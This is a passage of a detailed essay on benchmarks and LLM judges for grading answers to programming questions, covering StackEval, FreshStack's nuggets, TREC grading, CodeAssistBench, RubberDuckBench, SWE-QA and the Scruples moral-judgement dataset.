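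Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works when the test set has a different mix of good and bad answers from the labelled set, but it assumes the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) distinguishes between calibrating a judge once for all models and calibrating it separately for each. StackEval's labels come from four models, and its leaderboard includes stronger ones whose wrong answers may be harder to spot. Correcting every score with the same two numbers could therefore give some models an unfair advantage.

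### When the accepted answer misleads the judge

A judge model can agree with experts less with a wrong reference answer than with none. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 questions with answers, then asked experts to grade 1,200 answers to these questions and 40 others on maths and reasoning. They also made false versions of the reference answers that kept the style but changed the result. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' agreement with experts (Cohen's kappa) was 0.69 with the correct reference, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with a false one.

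Accepted answers on Stack Overflow can be wrong or out of date, and StackEval's manual review may not have caught them all. A less obvious problem is that a valid answer can differ from the accepted one. Krumdick and colleagues' results are of little help here because they chose questions with one clear answer. One StackEval question asks for the easiest current way to find the highest price in a list in Rust, where the standard maximum function doesn't work on decimal numbers. Suppose the accepted answer uses `fold` to go through the list and keep the larger number at each step. A model could instead suggest `max_by` with `total_cmp`, a comparison method that became part of standard Rust in 2022. Both return the same number for any ordinary list of prices.

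This alternative has a reasonable chance of being accepted under StackEval's instructions, which define an acceptable answer as one that lets the user proceed without further help, even if it isn't optimal. But the instructions also tell the judge to work out the core requirements from both the question and the reference, and never mention that a correct solution may look different from the reference, so a judge could easily treat `fold` as a requirement.

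The test on 136 questions can't show how often this happens, because the experts also compared each answer with the accepted one. If an expert and the judge both marked down a valid alternative for the same bad reason, the test would count it as agreement. A better check would collect answers that work but differ from the accepted answer, have experts grade them without seeing the accepted one, and count how many the judge rejects.

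Leaving the reference out isn't a good solution either. Krumdick and colleagues found that judge models without a correct reference agreed closely with experts only on questions the models could answer themselves. When GPT-4o compared pairs of answers to questions it had got wrong, using its own answer as the reference, its agreement with experts was only 0.16 (kappa).

### Answers that people disagree about

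All these calculations treat the experts' final label as the truth. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) examine what happens when the experts disagree. They reanalysed three software-engineering benchmarks in which people and judge models had rated code summaries, commit messages (programmers' descriptions of their changes) and code readability. Researchers usually combine the human ratings of each item into one label, such as the median, and report a single figure for how well the judge matches those labels.

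He and colleagues split the items by how much the human raters agreed. For commit messages, six people had rated how well each of 400 messages explained the reason for a change. The table gives their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha:

| Messages | Share | Between human raters | One human and the median of the others | GPT-4 and the human median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
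| Raters unanimous | 21% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Ratings within one point | 29% | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Ratings two or more points apart | 50% | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

The overall 0.69 looks healthy, but raters disagreed by at least two points on half of the messages. The overall figures also make GPT-4 look slightly better than a person, at 0.75 against 0.69. That comparison is unfair because a median smooths out individual quirks and is easier to match than another person's rating. When He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other five, people came out ahead overall. GPT-4 kept a small lead on the disputed messages, but it wasn't statistically significant. (The 0.58 on unanimous messages probably exaggerates GPT-4's weakness, since almost identical scores across items push alpha down.)

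Selecting the disputed items creates a second distortion. On code summaries where raters disagreed most about the content, GPT-4 Turbo matched the raters' median much better than people matched each other. He et al. then put a human rater in the judge's place and chose the items by the other raters' disagreements. This person had a similar lead, so the model's apparent superiority came from how the items were chosen.

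He and colleagues also tried Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, which were no more consistent with people than the older judges. People may disagree less about Stack Overflow answers than about summaries, because whether code solves a problem is less a matter of taste than whether a summary is clear. But Shah and colleagues don't report how often the first two experts disagreed before the third settled the label, so the roughly 21 mismatches could be clear errors by the judge or answers that the experts also disagreed about. Prosus' *ProLLM* (2024), an earlier account of the project, reports that the automatic grading was more accurate than the average domain expert. That claim depends on how Prosus scored the experts, and He and colleagues' results show how easily such a comparison can favour the machine.

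### StackUnseen: newer questions and lower scores

StackEval's questions and accepted answers were public for months or years before many of the models were trained. To reduce contamination, the team also built StackUnseen from recent questions and planned to update it twice a year. Toqan's *StackUnseen* (2024) lists 194 questions from March to May 2024, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. Every model did worse on them:

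| Model | StackEval | StackUnseen | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 95.5% | 83.0% | 12.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.5% | 76.3% | 13.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88.0% | 61.3% | 26.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 76.5% | 47.9% | 28.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54.4% | 22.2% | 32.2 |

Prosus presents a similar drop in an earlier comparison as proof of contamination. GPT-4 Turbo scored 90% on the old questions and 64% on 300 recent ones. But when the team removed the recent questions that depended on new software updates, the model scored 76%. So 12 of the 26 points came from the model not knowing about the new software, rather than from memorized answers.

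The other 14 points could come from contamination, but the newer questions may also have been harder. C++ became the most common language after Python, and Prosus notes that GPT-4 Turbo is noticeably weaker at C and C++. Programmers had also begun taking easy questions to chatbots. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* reports research suggesting that sites like Stack Overflow may become more specialized as routine questions move to AI tools.

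The judge may also have become less reliable. GPT-4 Turbo could answer only 61.3% of the new questions acceptably, so it probably relied more on the accepted answer and may have rejected more valid alternatives. If its sensitivity fell from 0.95 to 0.85, a model that answered 90% of questions well would score nine points lower even if its answers were just as good. The experts' labels cover only the older questions, so they can't be used to check this.

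The strongest models lost the fewest points, which is some evidence against contamination as the main cause, since larger models tend to memorize more. But they were also mostly newer and had probably been trained on text about more recent software. Better evidence is Stack Overflow's report that, over 25 months of updates, a given model did about 12% to 14% worse each year on StackUnseen. Contamination can explain a drop from old questions to new ones, but not a further drop between two sets that both appeared after the model's training. New software or harder questions must account for much of that decline. The old scores are probably somewhat inflated, but the gap between the two benchmarks doesn't show by how much.

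### The supply of new questions

Updating a benchmark like StackUnseen requires people to keep posting questions, and they have mostly stopped. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives counts from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for searching the site's own database:

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 (the peak year) | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
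| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

The database leaves out deleted questions. Older questions have had more time to be deleted, so the real fall is probably steeper. Chatbots are not the only cause. Using counts from the site's official API, Poleg (2026) points out in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that the decline began before generative AI, and that a moderators' strike in 2023 also disrupted the site. Techzine reports Stack Overflow's objection that the number of questions is not a good measure. It may be a poor measure of how useful the archive is to readers, but it is the one that matters for a benchmark that needs fresh questions.

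When the team collected its 194 questions in spring 2024, people were posting about 100,000 every three months. From May to July 2026, they posted 3,747. Collecting another 194 from those would require one question in 19 to have an upvote and an accepted answer with an upvote, contain no images or links, and pass the manual review. The 2024 questions can no longer be used instead, because newer models could have been trained on them in the two years since.

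## FreshStack: a long answer split into separate facts

StackEval's judge model gives each answer a single score, so it has to weigh everything in the answer at once. *FreshStack* (Thakur, Lin and colleagues, 2025) instead splits the accepted Stack Overflow answer into nuggets, short facts that a good answer should contain, and checks for each one separately. A grader can look for a nugget regardless of the answer's wording or length.

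### Where nuggets come from

Nuggets began in research on search systems. In 2003, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run every year by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked programs to answer "definition questions", whose answers combine several facts. An assessor first listed the relevant facts, or nuggets, each narrow enough for a yes-or-no decision. The assessor marked nuggets that a good answer must contain as "vital" and those that were useful but not essential as "okay", then checked which nuggets each answer contained. For a question about how to undo a commit in Git, the command would be vital, and a graphical program that does the same job would be okay.

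In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) found that NIST's assessors at TREC 2024 took about two and a half hours to write the nuggets for one question and about one hour to correct a language model's draft.

### From thread to nuggets

FreshStack tests retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model reads documents found by a search system before answering. To get questions too recent for models to have memorized, the team chose five topics that had appeared on Stack Overflow since 2023 and had at least 50 posts: LangChain, a toolkit for building programs around language models; Yolo 7 and 8, which detect objects in images; recent versions of the web frameworks Laravel and Angular; and the game engine Godot 4. They took the questions from an October 2024 data dump and kept only those with an accepted answer.

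GPT-4o then read each question with its accepted answer and listed the essential facts, called nuggets. Questions averaged 3.0 to 3.5 nuggets each, depending on the topic. FreshStack doesn't separate vital nuggets from okay ones.

For each topic, the team also collected code and documentation from four to ten GitHub projects and cut it into chunks. Several search systems picked out promising chunks, and GPT-4o decided whether each one supported each nugget.

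Graders usually judge whether a document is relevant to the question as a whole. That works for a short search query, but FreshStack's questions average 350 to 500 tokens, and between 44% and 83% of them contain code, depending on the topic. A document might solve the main problem, solve part of it, or only show a similar program, and graders can reasonably disagree about which of these counts as relevant. They can more easily decide whether a document contains one particular fact.

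### A LangChain question and its five nuggets

In one FreshStack question, a developer's program stores text in Chroma, a database that finds passages by meaning. The program uses an embedding function, which turns text into lists of numbers that a computer can compare. It had worked until a few days earlier, then failed with an error saying that the embedding function had the wrong signature, meaning that it didn't take the inputs Chroma expected. The accepted answer gives modified code that uses `HuggingFaceEmbeddings` instead of `SentenceTransformerEmbeddings`. From this thread, GPT-4o made five nuggets:

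1. The error comes from a signature mismatch when the program uses `SentenceTransformerEmbeddings`.
2. Using `HuggingFaceEmbeddings` instead resolves the error.
3. The program should import it from `langchain_community.embeddings`.
4. The program should set it up with a particular model name.
5. The program should pass it to `Chroma.from_documents`.

To grade a generated answer, a judge model labels each nugget as supported, partially supported or not supported. The score, which Thakur and colleagues took from TREC, is

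All Strict = number of fully supported nuggets / number of nuggets

so partial support earns nothing. Applied strictly, the nuggets would give these scores:

| Answer | Nuggets fully supported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The accepted answer | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.8 |
| "Use `HuggingFaceEmbeddings` from `langchain_community.embeddings` instead" | 2, 3 | 0.4 |
| "Upgrade LangChain to a version that works with the new Chroma" | None | 0 |

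The accepted answer doesn't get full marks because it never explains the error, and nugget 1 comes from the question. The second answer tells the developer what to change but leaves out details that an experienced programmer could fill in, so 0.4 is a reasonable score.

The zero is unfair, because upgrading is probably a better answer than the accepted one. According to LangChain's *Sentence Transformers on Hugging Face*, `SentenceTransformerEmbeddings` is another name for `HuggingFaceEmbeddings`, so swapping them should change nothing. LangChain's *Don't pass EF to chroma*, a note on a code change, describes a more likely cause. Chroma had changed how it handles embedding functions, which broke LangChain's code for creating a Chroma database, and LangChain fixed the problem on its side. The accepted answer's code also imports LangChain's Chroma class from the newer `langchain_community`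 package, which may be what solved the problem, but none of the five nuggets mentions that import.

Other advice would also score zero. In *L5*, a thread on DeepLearning.AI's forum, Swadesh1995 reported the same error, and a reply recommended installing the exact package versions the course used. People who call Chroma directly can use the adapter in Chroma's *Langchain Embeddings*, which makes LangChain's embedding functions fit Chroma's interface.

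A judge model may still have to reject these fixes even if it could identify them as correct. FreshStack's full grading prompt may differ, but the one in *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026), a newer benchmark that also uses nuggets, forbids the judge to give credit based on outside knowledge. That rule stops the judge from filling gaps in a weak answer, but it also makes every valid alternative fail unless the nuggets cover it.

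Checking against documentation could expose a mistaken accepted answer, but it didn't here. Thakur and colleagues show one document that GPT-4o matched to this question, a sample program that loads Nike's financial filings into Chroma. GPT-4o recorded it as supporting nuggets 2, 4 and 5. The program never mentions `SentenceTransformerEmbeddings` or the error, so it can't show that the swap fixes the error. It does contain the exact import line required by nugget 3, but GPT-4o missed this.

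### What the expert checked

One machine-learning researcher reviewed the nuggets for 60 randomly chosen LangChain questions:

| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of nuggets that are not minor or redundant | 90.1% |
| Recall | Share of the necessary nuggets that GPT-4o wrote | 96.6% |
| Groundedness | Share of nuggets with no invented content | 96.4% |

GPT-4o therefore summarises accepted answers well. But the researcher judged the nuggets against the accepted answer, so a nugget that repeats a mistake in that answer passes, and a list can have perfect recall even if the answer left out something important. The five nuggets above would do well on all three measures. The accepted answer is often not the one other readers prefer, as raters disagreed with a third of askers' choices.

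Minor nuggets affect scores more than readers might expect from the 90.1% figure. FreshStack gives every nugget equal weight, so if a question has three nuggets, a model that leaves out a trivial one loses a third of the marks.

The same expert checked 60 pairs in which GPT-4o had labeled the document as supporting the nugget, and rated 71.7% relevant, 11.7% partly relevant and 16.6% not relevant. The sample included no pairs that GPT-4o had labeled as unsupported, so it can't show how often GPT-4o misses support, as it did with the import line.

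### How generated answers scored

FreshStack is mainly for comparing search systems, but it also uses the nuggets to grade answers by five OpenAI models. On the LangChain questions, GPT-4.1 scored 0.564 with no documents and 0.625 with the 20 best documents found by a search based on the question. It scored 0.651 with documents found by searching with the nuggets themselves, which no real user could do.

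Even with that help, GPT-4.1 missed more than a third of the nuggets. Some of these misses must be real omissions and errors, but others could come from valid alternative answers, or from nuggets like number 1 above, which a helpful answer might not repeat. Thakur and colleagues didn't compare these grades with human ones, so the share of misses due to each cause is unknown.

Scoring by nuggets avoids ROUGE-L's penalty for extra words, but it can reward length. All Strict measures only recall, so a model that lists six possible fixes has more chances to include the accepted one and is not penalized if the other five are wrong. TREC reduces this problem by limiting answers to 400 words.

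Contamination is also likely by now. All the questions date from January 2023 to June 2024, and GPT-4.1's training data runs to June 2024. Without documents to read, GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o, whose training data ends in October 2023, on all five topics. GPT-4.1's training data may include some of the threads, or it may just include more about recent software. Thakur and colleagues planned to add new questions and retire old topics, but few people still post on the site where they would have to find new questions.

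### The questions that FreshStack dropped

After matching nuggets to documents, the team removed 11.8% of the questions because no document supported any of their nuggets, then another 34.2% because at least one nugget had no support. This left 672 questions. If both percentages are shares of the original total, the team removed 46% of the questions.

These filters make sense for FreshStack because a test of search systems needs questions that its documents can answer, but they make it less representative of what people ask. They are most likely to remove questions about undocumented software bugs, whose fixes may exist only in forum threads. They are also more likely to remove questions with many nuggets, since a single unsupported nugget is enough to exclude a question. GPT-4o's mistakes in matching documents could remove a good question or keep a bad one. Thakur and colleagues acknowledge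 that some of the discarded questions are valuable and that better search might find documents for them.

### Automatic and human grading at TREC

TREC provides the best evidence on whether a model can replace people in nugget grading. Its 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation used 301 questions from the logs of the search engine Bing, chosen because they need long answers with several parts. NIST's assessors graded the answers that 45 system entries gave to 56 of these questions. Pradeep and colleagues compared the assessors' grades with those of GPT-4o, which wrote its own nuggets and graded the answers against them. The main score counted only vital nuggets.

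They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. On the 36 questions for which assessors had edited a model's draft nuggets, the two rankings of the systems had a τ of 0.887. Ignoring ties, this means that about 94% of pairs of systems were in the same order in both rankings. On the 20 questions for which people wrote the nuggets from scratch, τ was 0.727. The smaller number of questions explains part of the drop, since 20 questions with edited nuggets gave 0.826. Assessors who start from a model's draft may also end up with nuggets closer to the model's.

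Agreement was much weaker when Pradeep and colleagues ranked the answers to one question at a time. The average τ for the 36 questions was 0.490, which means about three pairs in four were in the same order. The average rose to 0.662 when GPT-4o only did the grading, using nuggets edited by humans. They conclude that fully automatic grading can compare systems but is inadequate for finding what went wrong in a single answer.

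GPT-4o was also stricter than the assessors in 2024. On the edited nuggets, the assessors found full support in 35.6% of cases, and GPT-4o agreed in only two-thirds of those. It rarely found full support where the assessors had not. If full support counts as a yes and anything else as a no, the two agreed 85% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.65.

A year later, the bias was in the opposite direction. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, report scores for 20 entries that assessors and GPT-4.1 graded with the same human-edited nuggets. GPT-4.1 scored all 20 higher than the assessors did, with an average of 0.34 compared with 0.25. It gave one entry 0.50, while the assessors gave it 0.37. The judge model, the prompts and the type of question had all changed since 2024, so the cause of the reversal is unclear.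 Benchmark builders therefore can't use a judge's error rates from one year to correct scores in the next. As in 2024, agreement on the main score was highest when people edited the nuggets and the model only graded.

Like StackEval's test on 136 questions, these results don't show how often valid alternatives lose marks, because people and models marked the answers against the same kind of list. But TREC's lists draw on many relevant documents, so they are more likely than FreshStack's to cover several approaches.

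### Nuggets written as questions

*DoGMaTiQ* (2026) writes each nugget as a question with one or more answers, because a plain statement combines what the user needs with one way of meeting that need. For the LangChain example, the question could be "How can the developer make the program work with the current version of Chroma?", and the answers could include upgrading LangChain and using the accepted code. A response that recommends the upgrade would then get credit. An unlisted fix would still fail, unless the grader checked a condition that any working solution can meet, as CodeAssistBench does.

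## CodeAssistBench and RubberDuckBench: conditions that any good answer must meet

Kim and colleagues built CodeAssistBench at Amazon Web Services and revised it in January 2026. It grades answers by satisfaction conditions, which specify what the asker needs but not how to provide it. For FreshStack's LangChain question, the condition could be that the program creates its Chroma database without the signature error.

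### From GitHub issues to test questions

A GitHub issue is a thread in which someone reports a bug or asks a question about a project, and its maintainers reply. Kim and colleagues collected 25,656 issues from 70 popular projects of any age and 700 created after November 2024, favouring projects that had closed the most issues labelled "question" or "help wanted".

Simple software rules removed threads with only one participant and threads that contained a link, image or video. A language model then answered seven yes-or-no questions about each remaining thread, which covered whether:

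- someone other than the asker solved the problem
- the asker confirmed that the solution worked
- the problem was a specific technical one, not a feature request, an opinion or an open-ended question
- the thread contained a clear, definitive solution
- a reader could apply that solution without further information
- the thread contained personal information
- the problem and its solution could still be reproduced in April 2025.

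Only 3,342 issues (13%) passed. The team dropped another 56 because the project wouldn't build, which left 3,286.

An asker's report that a fix worked is better evidence than an acceptance mark alone. But many people never write back, and CodeAssistBench's filter removes their questions, which may be just as good. It also removes questions about which of two libraries to choose, although a condition could describe what a useful recommendation must take into account. CodeAssistBench therefore tests its method only on questions that already have a definite solution.

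### Writing a condition at the right level

Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, reads each thread and writes the conditions. Its instructions include a scale with three examples about `numpy.where`, a function in NumPy, the Python library for working with large arrays of numbers. The function picks between two values for each item in an array, and can be used to replace every negative number with zero.

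| Level | Example in the instructions | Effect on grading |
|---|---|---|
| Too specific | "Use numpy.where(...)" | Fails other methods that work, such as selecting the negative numbers and overwriting them |
| Right | "Vectorized conditional selection" | Passes any method that handles the whole array at once |
| Too general | "A working solution" | Leaves the judge model to decide what the asker needed |

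Even the middle version rejects a program that goes through the numbers one at a time, which is fair only if the asker wanted speed. The instructions try to prevent this by requiring each condition to rest on something the user wrote. A condition must also fit more than one solution, have a clear pass or fail, and describe the problem rather than the method. A further check discards any condition whose explanation doesn't cite evidence from the thread, and a thread with no conditions left is dropped.

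Details of the maintainer's answer can still get into a condition. In an example that Kim and colleagues used to train human reviewers, someone can't start a camera's video stream because the camera uses an audio format called G.711. The model's two conditions are that a good answer must confirm that the video can play without support for the audio format, and must explain how the player handles unsupported formats. The example marks both as correct, the second partly because the maintainer explained that the player drops unsupported audio automatically. An answer that only gave a setting to turn the audio off would let the asker watch the video, but a strict judge might fail it for not explaining what the player does.

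### The user, the assistant and the judge

CodeAssistBench tests a conversation, whereas StackEval and InfiBench test a single reply. One language model plays the user. It opens with the question from the issue, compares each reply with the conditions and asks follow-up questions. To make the user's messages realistic, the software shows this model how real users responded to similar messages from maintainers. The model being tested plays the maintainer and can read the project's files and run commands, with up to five such steps before each reply. The conversation ends when the user is satisfied or after ten turns.

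A judge model then reads the answer alongside the original thread, the conditions and the results of any test run. It marks each condition as met or not and gives one of three verdicts. "Correct" means the answer is accurate and meets every condition, "partially correct" covers minor flaws or unmet conditions, and "incorrect" covers major errors. If the question comes with a runnable copy of the project and the build or test fails, the answer is incorrect, however good the explanation. But only 238 of the 3,286 questions (7%) have a runnable copy that the team built successfully, so the judge has to decide the rest by reading.

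In one issue, a user wanted to change the ports (numbered channels for network connections) of an application and its Cloudflare proxy because they clashed with other programs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini met all three conditions by explaining how to change the application's port, noting that the proxy's port didn't need to be exposed, and supplying a configuration file with no conflicts. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 didn't give clear or correct guidance on the proxy. A software test could check the configuration file, but not whether the model had told the user not to change the proxy.

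The judge has access to the maintainer's solution, so it could mark down a valid alternative for differing from it, as could StackEval's judge. The simulated user may instead raise scores. It has access to the conditions, some of which emerged only late in the real thread, and its follow-up questions could guide a model towards them.

### Are the conditions right?

Kim and colleagues had 21 contractors with programming experience review the conditions for 70 issues, ten in each of seven programming languages, with three reviewers per issue. The reviewers judged 86.3% of 663 conditions accurate. That total appears to count each condition once per reviewer, so there were probably 221 different conditions, or about three per issue.

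The other result, 65.7% complete, is measured over whole issues. It matches the 138 of 210 reviews in which the reviewer had no condition to add. In the other 72, the reviewer thought the model had missed something the user needed.

Missing conditions seem more likely to help models than hurt them, because an answer that leaves out something the user needed can still pass. Kim and colleagues worry that missing conditions may penalize models unfairly, but inaccurate conditions do that, since a "correct" verdict requires an answer to meet every condition. If 13.7% of conditions are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, more than a third of issues contain at least one wrong condition, though the share would be smaller if the errors cluster in a few issues.

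The results vary a lot by language. Reviewers found 96.7% of the lists complete for C but only 26.7% for C++, although they judged 97.9% of the C++ conditions accurate. With only ten issues per language, some of that variation probably comes from the reviewers. Two reviewers gave the same judgement 82.4% of the time on average, but for some pairs Cohen's kappa was low or negative.

### How often the judge agrees with people

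To check the judge, two engineers independently graded 310 answers by GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7, using the same instructions as the judge. They made three decisions about each answer and agreed on 728 of the 930 decisions (78.28%, kappa 0.68).

| Decision | The two engineers | Judge and engineer 1 | Judge and engineer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical correctness | 75.2% | 65.2% | 53.9% |
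| Overall verdict | 74.8% | 66.5% | 56.1% |
| Too long, too short or about right | 84.8% | 79.0% | 74.8% |
| All three | 78.3% | 70.2% | 61.6% |

On average, the judge agreed with an engineer 65.92% of the time. Kim and colleagues note that this is 84.2% of the engineers' agreement with each other, but the comparison makes the judge look more reliable than it is, because some agreement happens by chance and the easier decision about length raises the average. The benchmark's scores depend on the verdict, where the judge agreed with the engineers only 61.3% of the time. The engineers' own kappa on verdicts was 0.62, which implies chance agreement of about 34%. If the judge gave the three verdicts in similar proportions to the engineers, its kappa would be about 0.4.

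The judge and the engineers agreed least on problems with software dependencies, such as conflicting package versions, where they gave the same verdict 55.6% of the time. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that models struggle with such problems, but the rate only measures how often the judge matched the engineers. It doesn't show whether the judge was too strict or too lenient. The engineers worked from the judge's instructions, so they could share its mistakes, as StackEval's experts could.

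Kim and colleagues suggest that conversations are harder to grade than single replies. For example, a judge may give credit for a good early suggestion, while a person gives credit only for the final fix. An early misunderstanding can also affect the rest of the conversation.

The judge rated 40% to 60% of the models' answers as verbose, and hardly any as too short. Length doesn't affect the verdict, so long answers have the same advantage as under FreshStack's nuggets. The separate verbosity rating at least lets readers see when a model is doing well by writing too much. The judge and the engineers also agreed more on this rating than on the other two decisions.

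### Comparing 16% with 70% to 83%

Kim and colleagues contrast their results with those on Stack Overflow questions, where they say that models succeed 70% to 83% of the time. The best model on CodeAssistBench's newer projects was correct 16.49% of the time. They present this as evidence that questions about a whole project are much harder than standalone questions. That is plausible, but the figures differ in nearly every other way too:

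| | InfiBench | StackUnseen | CodeAssistBench, newer projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 70.64% | 83.0% | 16.49% |
| Model | GPT-4 | o1-preview | GPT-4.1 mini |
| What the score counts | Points, including part marks, from the best of ten tries | Answers that let the user proceed | Answers that are accurate and meet every condition |
| Grader | Mostly keyword rules and tests | Judge model with the accepted answer | Judge model with the conditions and thread |
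| Questions | Stack Overflow, up to June 2023 | Stack Overflow, March to May 2024 | GitHub projects created after November 2024 |

Kim and colleagues attribute the 83.0% to StackEval, where o1-preview scored 95.5%, but it matches that model's result on StackUnseen.

The strict definition of success accounts for some of the gap. Another 30.41% of GPT-4.1 mini's answers on newer projects were partially correct. On the older projects, 29.14% were correct and 36.86% partially correct, a total of 66%. Some of the partially correct answers would probably count as acceptable on StackEval's scale, though nobody has graded the same answers both ways.

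The 16.49% also comes from a small sample. To save money, the team tested models on only 544 of the 3,286 issues. The percentages fit 194 issues from newer projects and 350 from older ones, so 16.49% would be 32 correct answers out of 194. From sampling error alone, the true rate could be between about 11% and 22%. The models also all date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

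To find out why newer projects were harder, Kim and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 3.7 build a small artificial project around each of 50 issues from those projects, using versions of languages and libraries it knew from training. The model solved 74% of the issues in the artificial projects, compared with 11.34% of the issues in the real newer projects. Kim and colleagues conclude that the main problem is software released after a model's training.

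But the experiment changed several things at once. The artificial projects were about 60% as large as the real ones and better documented, and the model being tested had written them. Claude Sonnet 3.7 also solved only 25.71% of the issues from older projects, most of which should have used software it knew. So out-of-date knowledge probably explains part of the difference between newer and older projects, but it can't explain most of the gap to 74%.

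### RubberDuckBench: rubrics written and applied by hand

CodeAssistBench mainly saves expert time. *RubberDuckBench* (Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues, 2026) used that time and ended up with 15 questions. They come from code reviews on GitHub, where programmers comment on a proposed change before the project adopts it. Like CodeAssistBench's questions, each depends on a particular project.

Most review comments make poor test questions because they suggest small edits or discuss what the program should do. In a sample of 300, between 23% and 49% of the comments, depending on the programming language, required reasoning about how the code behaves. Claude Opus 4.1 rewrote comments as questions and picked out the suitable ones, and 78% of its picks were right. Three of the researchers had to agree on each question, and they kept the first five suitable ones in each of Java, Python and C++.

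In one C++ review, a programmer had replaced square brackets with a function called `at` to look up a value in a map, a table that pairs keys with values. When the reviewer asked why, the programmer replied that the map is essentially constant once the program has set it up, and that square brackets can't be used because they can also add new entries.

The rubric for the rewritten question has seven points. Two are for recognizing that the two methods differ, three for explaining what happens when a key is missing, and two for explaining that square brackets don't work here because the surrounding function isn't allowed to change anything. An answer starts with full marks and loses points for errors. Of the three points for missing keys, it loses one if it doesn't mention that this program never looks up a missing key, and two if it suggests that missing keys are a real concern. Across the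 benchmark, false statements lose more points than omissions.

This rubric allows for differently worded answers. A model could say that the methods differ if a key is missing, or that they behave the same if the key is present, and either answer could be right. But a full score requires more than the reviewer needed. The programmer's own reply would score six at most, because it never mentions that the program only looks up keys that exist. Like the people who wrote InfiBench's human answers, the programmer was answering a shorter question.

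Each rubric took an average of 12 person-hours, about 180 for the whole set. The researchers wrote small programs to confirm the right answers. They also tried the rubrics on a sample of model answers and then revised them, a method borrowed from the marking of American school exams.

The researchers then tested 20 models, with three tries per question, and three of them graded all the answers by hand. Their scores were almost identical, with an intraclass correlation (a measure of how closely graders' scores match, with a maximum of 1) of 0.991. When they used a judge model instead, the figure was 0.709, and some scores were off by more than 20%. The graders had been trained in these rubrics, so the 0.991 shows that trained people can apply them consistently. As with InfiBench, it doesn't show that other programmers would have chosen the same criteria.

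On RubberDuckBench, the models averaged 60.17%. Grok 4 came first with 69.29%, but 15 questions were too few to show that it was better than the next 12 models. No model got full marks on more than two questions in all three tries. On average, models gave false information on 58.3% of the questions. An answer can therefore earn most of the points and still mislead the user, and a single percentage doesn't show this. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

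### SWE-QA and DeepRepoQA: five separate scores

In *SWE-QA*, Peng, Shi and colleagues (2025) graded answers about code projects on several qualities at once. They studied questions from 77,100 GitHub issues, turned the common types into templates, and had a language model write new questions about 15 Python projects. Experts checked and revised the 720 questions and their reference answers, which average 267 words. The questions are modeled on real ones, but nobody had asked them, so graders can't check an answer against an asker's needs.

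A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares each answer with the reference and awards up to 20 points each for correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and reasoning. Its instructions, the opposite of CodeAssistBench's, tell it to compare the two answers point by point and to lower the score for "any deviation, omission, or inaccuracy". That suits a question with one answer, such as where a project defines a function, but it could penalize a good explanation of a design choice for taking a different approach from the reference.

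Adding up the five scores can also hide low scores for correctness and completeness. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 61.41 out of 100 without seeing any of the code, only about nine points less than the best system that could explore it, which scored 70.79. More than half of GPT-5.1's total came from relevance and clarity, where it did about as well as systems that could read the project. It got 9.62 for correctness and 7.37 for completeness.

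Three engineers who weren't involved in the research graded GPT-5.1's answers under five set-ups. They ranked the set-ups in the same order as the judge but gave higher scores. Their scores for the best and worst set-ups were 16 points apart, compared with nine for the judge.

*DEEPREPOQA* (Peng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used the same questions and five qualities to test a new system for searching code. It averaged the scores of three judge models from different companies, which ranked the systems identically. In comparisons between pairs of systems, the judges and a panel of three human experts agreed on which was better 88.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.725. This is much higher than the 65.92% for CodeAssistBench's judge, but it concerns average scores over many answers. At TREC, too, automatic grading matched people better on averages than on single questions.

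Changing the judges can also change how far apart two models seem. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the only judge, GPT-5.1 beat Kimi K2 by 9.9 points when neither could see the code. With the three newer judges, its lead was 1.5 points. The second comparison also used new answers, so the judges may not be the only cause.

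## Advice and moral-judgement forums: questions with no single right answer

Every question on Reddit's r/AmITheAsshole asks for an opinion, the kind of question that CodeAssistBench drops and that Stack Overflow closed for most of its history. People describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers reply "YTA" if they think the poster is in the wrong, "NTA" if the other person is, "ESH" if everybody is, "NAH" if nobody is, and "INFO" if they need to know more. One poster, for example, asked about shutting the door on an insurance salesman before he could speak. There is no right answer to look up for such a question, but a benchmark builder can count the replies.

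### Scruples: forecasting the split

*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) collected 32,766 of these stories, posted between November 2018 and April 2019, with 626,714 verdicts. Software extracted the verdict from each comment that replied directly to the post. All seven people who judged the salesman story sided with the poster, but readers often disagree with each other, so the dataset stores the count for each of the five verdicts and a model has to predict how the community divided. This tests whether a model can predict what a group of people think, but not whether the group is right.

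The main score is the log loss, also called cross-entropy:

loss = −Σ (share of readers who gave the verdict) × ln(probability the model gave it)

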